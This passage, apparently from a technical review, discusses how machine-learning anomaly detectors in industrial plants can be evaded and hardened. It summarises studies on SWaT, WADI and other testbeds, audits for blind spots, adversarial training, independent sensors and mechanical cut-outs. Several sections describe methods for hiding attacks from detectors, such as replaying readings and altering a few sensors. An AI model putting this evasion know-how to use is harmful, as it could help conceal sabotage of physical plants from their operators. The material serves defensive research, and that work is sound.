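They expect an active defence to be more resilient. It slightly changes actuator commands and sensor readings, staying within the normal noise so that the changes don't affect how the plant behaves. A randomised procedure chooses which components of the data go into the signature, including weak patterns that an ordinary analysis might discard. An attacker who knows the general method would still not know which patterns the monitor was checking.

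This resembles a watermark, but the secret covers the choice of patterns as well as the added signal. The study explores whether such a defence is feasible and what it would require, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would catch an attacker or how many false alarms it would raise. Keeping the changes within the noise keeps their effect on operation small, but it also limits how quickly a monitor can recognise them, as in the thermometer example. A plant would also have to show that even these small changes to a reactor's commands were safe in every operating state.

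The study is not entirely consistent about secrecy. It says that "security by obscurity is never an effective approach", yet its passive defence depends on an obscure signature. It also argues that state-sponsored attackers can get past secret keys with enough computing power. That is true of short or badly designed keys, but computing power alone won't find a long random key unless there is a faster method than trying every key. Theft and queries are the more realistic dangers.

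### Data, insiders and inspectors

Keeping a detector secret doesn't stop others from observing the process it monitors. Recordings of normal operation can be enough to hide an attack, so secrecy can't replace protecting the historian that stores them. Secrecy also doesn't improve the detector's response to ordinary faults, which happen regardless of what anyone knows about the detector.

Insiders are another weakness. Li and colleagues reject obscurity partly because they believe most breaches involve insiders. A technician who installs a hidden detector knows that it exists, and an administrator may be able to copy its key. A company can limit the damage by generating keys on the detector's own computer, giving few people access and replacing the keys when staff leave, but former staff will still know that the detector exists.

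Hiding a detector from the plant's own staff creates other problems. Someone has to know what its alarms mean and how to respond. Maintenance staff who don't know about the detector could set it off by recalibrating a sensor, or disable it by replacing one. Operators are also less likely to trust an alarm if nobody can tell them which readings caused it.

Inspectors face a similar difficulty because they can't assess a detector they don't know about, and a buyer can't check a vendor's claims about a secret scoring rule. A public design with a secret key is much easier to examine, because inspectors can generate their own keys and measure how detection and false alarms vary between them, without needing the plant's key. However, their results describe typical keys, and the plant's key may be worse, so someone the plant trusts has to test it separately.

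Defences that keep changing are even harder to certify. If an operator replaces a pool of detectors every few hours, testing one pool doesn't directly cover the next. A regulator would have to approve the procedure that produces the detectors, along with automatic checks that each new pool must pass before it goes into service.

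## Auditing for blind spots and adding independent checks

A defender can run the offline search for blind spots as an audit, before an attacker does. The defender has the real model, its threshold and the plant's recordings, so they don't have to guess whether a finding on a surrogate will transfer. The plant's engineers can also judge which harmful changes are physically possible, which other alarms would go off, and who could reach the sensors involved.

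Defenders are at a disadvantage because an audit has to look for every blind spot, while an attacker needs only one. The hydraulic rig's 17 channels form 3,213 different sets of one to four channels, and 100 sensors would form about 4.1 million. Chebolu and colleagues calculate one visibility margin, the evidence that a unit of harm must leave in the detector's residual, in about 85 microseconds. At that speed, 4.1 million sets would take about six minutes for one task and one operating state. People then have to decide whether the failures are realistic and inspect the sensors, which takes longer than the computation.

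An audit also needs a definition of harm. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, a study of Purdue University's research reactor, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) count false data as successful only if they harm the plant's operation. A detector passes if it raises an alarm before the error grows large enough to do damage. If an error of 5°C in the heated pipe would ruin a seal, a detector that tolerates errors of up to 2°C passes and one that tolerates 9°C fails.

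### Deciding what to check first

Chebolu and colleagues tested whether the margin helps auditors who have time for only a few checks. Each case combined a set of hydraulic channels, a task, and a recorded cycle that the task model had judged correctly without an alarm. A case counted as a verified failure if a numerical search found a change that made a component look healthier than it was and raised no alarm.

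The researchers used 520 cases to settle the details of the rankings and kept another 680, with different sets of channels and 94 failures, for the test. The table gives the median number of failures found over five splits of the data, each with about 136 cases and 19 failures.

| Order of checking | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 | First 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
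| Closest to the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Task most sensitive to the channels | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Lowest visibility margin | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Ten random checks should find about 1.4 failures on average, so the median of zero is probably partly due to bad luck. Ordering checks by closeness to the threshold worked poorly, and over 50 checks it did slightly worse than random order.

The third ranking uses the task gradient, which measures how strongly the task model responds to the channels and does not depend on the detector. It did about as well as the margin, so an auditor who only wants a list of places to look could use this simpler measure. But the margin also identifies which changes the detector barely responds to, and therefore what kind of measurement would help.

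Even the two best rankings found only about a fifth of the failures in ten checks, so a short audit can reveal blind spots but cannot rule them out. The thresholds were also low, set to flag about 5% of normal validation data. With a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, they would be higher, and the same audit would probably find more failures.

The audit has to search for harm as well as invisibility. For the GDN detector, a search for the changes that did the most harm per unit of evidence found 24 to 34 vulnerable combinations of channels and task out of 128, depending on the split. A search for the least visible changes found only 12 on the one split for which the researchers report it.

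Once an audit has found a failure, engineers need to know which part of the detector to repair. Shi and colleagues propose checking each stage in turn. The model of normal operation may be out of date, the residuals may barely differ between normal and harmful readings, or the residuals may differ clearly but the scoring rule or threshold fails to use the difference. A better model of normal operation doesn't necessarily help. In their case study, one detector's residuals scored 0.573 on a measure of how well they separated attacks from normal operation. A change to the detector's model lowered that score to 0.452 with one set of normal data as the reference and raised it to 0.593 with another.

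### Leaving out a class on purpose

Another audit needs only normal data sorted into kinds, without a task model or a list of compromised sensors. *Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance* (Keevers, 2020), a report from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes a system that fits a separate detector to each kind and raises an alarm only if every detector flags a reading. To test the system, Keevers removes the detector for one kind and counts how many readings of that kind all the remaining detectors flag. The removed kind stands in for an anomaly that the system was not trained on.

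Keevers tried this on handwritten digits, training one autoencoder per digit and setting each to flag about 20% of the images of its own digit. For seven of the ten digits, the remaining detectors rejected between 77% and 91% of the images. They rejected only 29% of 9s, 24% of 7s and 1% of 1s. The detector for 8s flagged 19% of 8s but only 2% of 1s, so it rated 1s as more normal than the digit it was trained on.

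By contrast, the detector for 1s rejected nearly all other digits. Keevers suggests that a network trained on complicated digits also learns to reproduce straight lines, whereas one trained on 1s never learns loops and curves. A test with random noise would have missed the problem because the detectors rejected almost all noise.

A plant could run the same test on its operating modes. It might leave out standby and find that the detectors for full load, half load and cleaning all accept standby readings as normal. They would then probably also accept a fault that looks like standby. The test can only find gaps that resemble a known normal mode, so it can't show whether the detectors would miss the many faults that don't resemble one.

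The same idea works for detectors that train on labelled attacks as well as normal data. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) notes that these detectors are often reported to have detection rates above 99%, but usually in tests on the types of attack they trained on. When the researchers left attack types out of training, the detection rates for some of them fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

### Adding a measurement the attacker doesn't control

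The most dependable repair for an exact blind spot is another measurement. Chebolu and colleagues showed this on Indian crop data, where the task was to predict yield from rainfall, temperature, irrigated area, nitrogen fertiliser and acreage. An attacker could control any of 31 combinations of these five sources, and six combinations allowed a harmful change that the detector couldn't detect. A direct check on fertiliser cut the six to two, and a further check on acreage removed the last two.

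The two-thermometer example shows why this works. The visibility margin for the water temperature is zero if an attacker controls both A and B. Suppose the plant installs a third thermometer, C, with its own wiring and its own connection to the detector, and the detector also compares C with the average of A and B. If noise in this comparison has a standard deviation of 0.2°C, a false shift of 1°C in both A and B moves the new residual by five standard deviations, so the margin rises from zero to five.

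Chebolu and colleagues prove, using a linear approximation, that adding an independent check can never lower the margin, because the detector's total evidence is a sum of squares and a new check adds a term that can't be negative. However, the proof doesn't account for alarms. The new check will produce some false alarms of its own, and the operator may have to raise thresholds to stay within the false-alarm limit.

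Knowing about thermometer C helps an attacker little unless they can also alter its readings. An attacker who can alter all three thermometers can shift their readings equally and restore the blind spot, so C should not share a cabinet, a controller or a maintenance password with A and B. C also doesn't help detect a stuck heater, and detecting one requires measuring something else, such as the heater's power, or setting a limit on the temperature itself.

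Unaltered sensors can reveal an attack. In BATADAL, a public dataset from a simulated water network, replayed readings conceal some of the attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, still detected them through related sensors whose readings had not been replayed, such as pressure sensors elsewhere in the network.

### Training on manipulated readings

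Adversarial training adds examples of evasive readings to the training data so that a model learns to recognise them. It requires no new instruments, but the evidence that it works is mixed.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied recurrent neural networks on recordings from the SWaT and WADI testbeds. They simulated an insider attacker who knew the detector completely and could alter data on the way to the controllers.

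| Manipulation | SWaT accuracy | SWaT recall | WADI accuracy | WADI recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.4% | 0.86 | 71.4% | 0.70 |
| Sensor readings, by 1% | 52.4% | 0.53 | 52.9% | 0.65 |
| Sensor readings, by 10%, and actuator states | 28.8% | 0.84 | 32.2% | 0.95 |

The study's headline result is a fall in accuracy from 89.4% to 28.8%. Recall barely changed in that test because the detector still flagged most anomalous readings, but accuracy fell because it also flagged a great many normal ones. The smaller manipulation matters more for blind spots because it cut recall on SWaT from 0.86 to 0.53.

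As a second layer, SWaT also has 23 fixed rules that engineers derived from its design, such as which valve must open when a tank runs low. These rules caught 88% of the manipulated readings. One rule accounted for 71% of those catches, and seven rules never caught anything. When the attacker could test readings on a copy of the rule checker, the rules stopped catching them, and the detector's accuracy fell to 39.6%. Again, most of the drop came from false alarms, and recall was still 0.76.

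As a defence, Jia and colleagues trained two separate classifiers, a neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), to tell original readings from manipulated ones. Both were nearly perfect on the kind of manipulation they had trained on. On SWaT, however, classifiers trained on 10% changes to sensors were no better than chance at detecting 1% changes. When trained on the smallest changes, the random forest recognised all four kinds of manipulation 99% of the time, while the neural network's accuracy ranged from 78% to 99%. The random forest also did well on WADI whatever it had trained on.

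These results don't show how well the classifiers would perform against an attacker who knows about them, because the researchers designed the manipulations to mislead the original detector. Half of the test data were manipulated, so the results give little indication of how common false alarms would be in a plant where manipulation is rare.

Later studies report more encouraging results but leave the same question open. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, report that a model trained on adversarial examples reached 95% accuracy on real SWaT attacks it had not trained on, which is evidence of some generalisation. But only about 12% of the readings in one widely used version of the SWaT data come from attacks, so on a similar mix a model that never raised an alarm would be about 88% accurate. The recorded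 attacks were also not designed to evade this model.

*ARTA* (2026) trains a detector together with a second network that learns which small parts of the data to corrupt. As noise increased, the detector's performance declined more gradually than its competitors' did. Resistance to noise is useful in a plant with ageing sensors, but it is a weaker property than resistance to an informed attacker.

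*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) instead retrains the model whose forecasts people act on, using manipulated data that the detector misses. This leaves the blind spot open but aims to reduce the harm an attack can do through it. The remaining forecast error per unit of manipulation was 0.35 with an autoencoder as the detector and 0.45 with a simpler detector, although the two tests set up the attack differently.

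Retraining cannremove a blind spot that comes from the scoring rule, such as the thermometer detector's blindness to shared shifts. It also cannot teach a detector to flag replayed readings in a steady plant without flagging normal operation too. For other blind spots, an attacker who obtains the retrained detector can repeat the search, so a defender should also repeat it after retraining and judge the detector only by the second result.

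### When evading the detector spoils the attack

Physical laws can prevent an attack that evades detection from doing damage. In the same 2019 study, Kravchik and Shabtai took a recorded SWaT attack that reports a falsely high tank level, so that the controller lets the tank run too low. Against a network that monitored only that level sensor, they found altered readings that raised no alarm and would still have emptied the tank. When they added one related sensor to the network, the readings that escaped detection would no longer have emptied the tank. An autoencoder gave the same result.

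For some other attacks, evasion failed even against a one-sensor model. It failed in every experiment when the researchers allowed only small changes. They attribute this to physics and control logic, which constrain plant data but not ordinary images.

This seems to contradict Erba and colleagues' result on WADI, where altering four of 82 sensors hid most anomalous readings. The results probably differ because the false readings served different purposes. In Kravchik and Shabtai's example, the same false level had to make the controller act wrongly and also avoid detection, and these aims conflicted. Erba and colleagues' attacker only had to conceal an anomaly already under way. Physical consistency therefore protects better against false readings that cause harm than against those that conceal it.

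Kravchik and Shabtai also acknowledge limits to their result. They tested only attacks in the recordings, and judged the physical effect using a model built without data from the plant in those conditions. They left tests on a real system to future work.

Plants can specify physical relations themselves instead of leaving a neural network to learn them, but doing so by hand is hard. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues mention in *GeCos Replacing Experts* that experts from Singapore's water agency failed to derive a model of SWaT after months of work. Models made by experts also tend to be incomplete, which can let attacks go undetected.

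The GeCo detector tries simple formulas on past recordings and keeps the best one for each sensor. For one SWaT tank, it predicts that the level will equal the previous level, plus 0.192 times the inflow, minus 0.197 times the outflow, plus a small constant. An engineer can quickly see that this formula makes sense and that it is no help if all three readings are false. GeCo performed about as well as rules derived by experts. Attackers can also study a readable model more easily, but they still have to control every reading in the formula to exploit it.

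### Limits and shutdowns outside the model

Every repair so far relies on data reaching a computer intact. A mechanical switch clamped to the heated pipe works without that data, because it has its own sensing element and cuts the heater's power at 85°C, whatever the readings from thermometers A, B and C. It would stop the overheating even if an attacker replayed yesterday's readings to every detector in the plant.

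The limit alarm at 75°C is weaker because it uses the thermometers' readings, so it can't catch a replay. Neither device can do much about harm that stays within its limits, as the low detection rates of limit alarms in Blakely's tests showed. A slow leak or a worn bearing may never trip either one. The devices limit how severe the damage can get, and the learned detector has to catch problems that don't trip them.

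An attacker who knows about the switch has to reach it physically or do damage at temperatures too low to trip it. Electronic shutdown systems need more care because they have software and sometimes network connections. The Triton malware, discovered in 2017, targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Shutdown devices may not operate for years, so they can also fail unnoticed. Staff have to test them regularly and remove any temporary bypass after maintenance.

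Installing a learned detector can weaken independent checks if people come to depend on the detector. CISA warns that operators may miss safety information when an AI system misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. It also lists "safety-process bypasses" among the significant risks of adding AI to plants. An operator should not retire a limit alarm just because the new detector usually reacts sooner.

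### Keeping the records clean

The recordings in the historian need protection from alteration as well as theft, because the audit depends on them. If an attack or an old fault was recorded as normal operation, both the audit and the detector can give wrong results.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tested this with 11 detectors on SWaT. The researchers added attack readings equal to 1% to 10% of the clean training data, as might happen when someone merges archives or forgets to label an incident. This most harmed detectors that judge a reading by its distance from neighbouring readings or by the density of readings around it. Principal component analysis and isolation forests were among the more stable, and neural networks fell in between. Adding modest random noise to stored readings did little harm.

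A detector's performance on clean data didn't predict how well it would withstand contamination, so auditors have to test that separately. According to the study, its results may be optimistic because it set the thresholds on clean, labelled data, which most plants don't have.

An auditor should keep a protected copy of recordings that engineers have checked, and repeat the audit whenever the plant changes or someone retrains the detector. The audit also creates a new target for attackers, because it puts operational data next to a working copy of the detector and a list of its failures. CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers plan a more precise physical effect. It makes sense to run the audit on an isolated computer and then delete any files that are no longer needed.

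### Whether to publish the results

An attacker who obtained a detailed audit report could skip the offline search entirely. But if the plant keeps the report to itself, every other site with the same detector stays exposed, and buyers can't tell a well-tested product from a poor one. Software makers face a similar choice with security flaws, but they can often distribute a fix within days, whereas closing a blind spot that needs a new sensor may have to wait for the next planned shutdown.

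Publishing a blind spot does less harm if attackers could work it out anyway. Change-point detection misses constant offsets, but this follows from its formula, so keeping it secret protects nobody. A list of the sensors that share a cabinet at one plant, with the margin for each combination, is much harder to obtain elsewhere and is mainly useful to someone planning to attack that plant.

Research groups already make this kind of distinction. Chebolu and colleagues, for example, released their audit tool but ran it only on public datasets. Attackers can also use the tool, but they need a model and data to run it on, which defenders already have.

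CISA's guidance is labeled "clear" under the Traffic Light Protocol, which marks how widely recipients may share a document. That label is for information with little or no foreseeable risk of misuse. Plants could grade their reports in the same way. They could describe the general weakness of a scoring rule in a "clear" report and send the affected settings to the vendor, the regulator and other operators of the product under a stricter label. They could keep the exact sensor combinations between themselves and the few people who have to fix the blind spot.

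How much a plant should keep secret after a repair depends on the kind of repair. A plant can disclose that it has a mechanical cut-out or a separately wired thermometer without losing much protection, because an attacker who knows about the device still has to reach it. If the only repair was to retrain the detector, the old report remains sensitive because it shows an attacker where to start searching the new version for blind spots.
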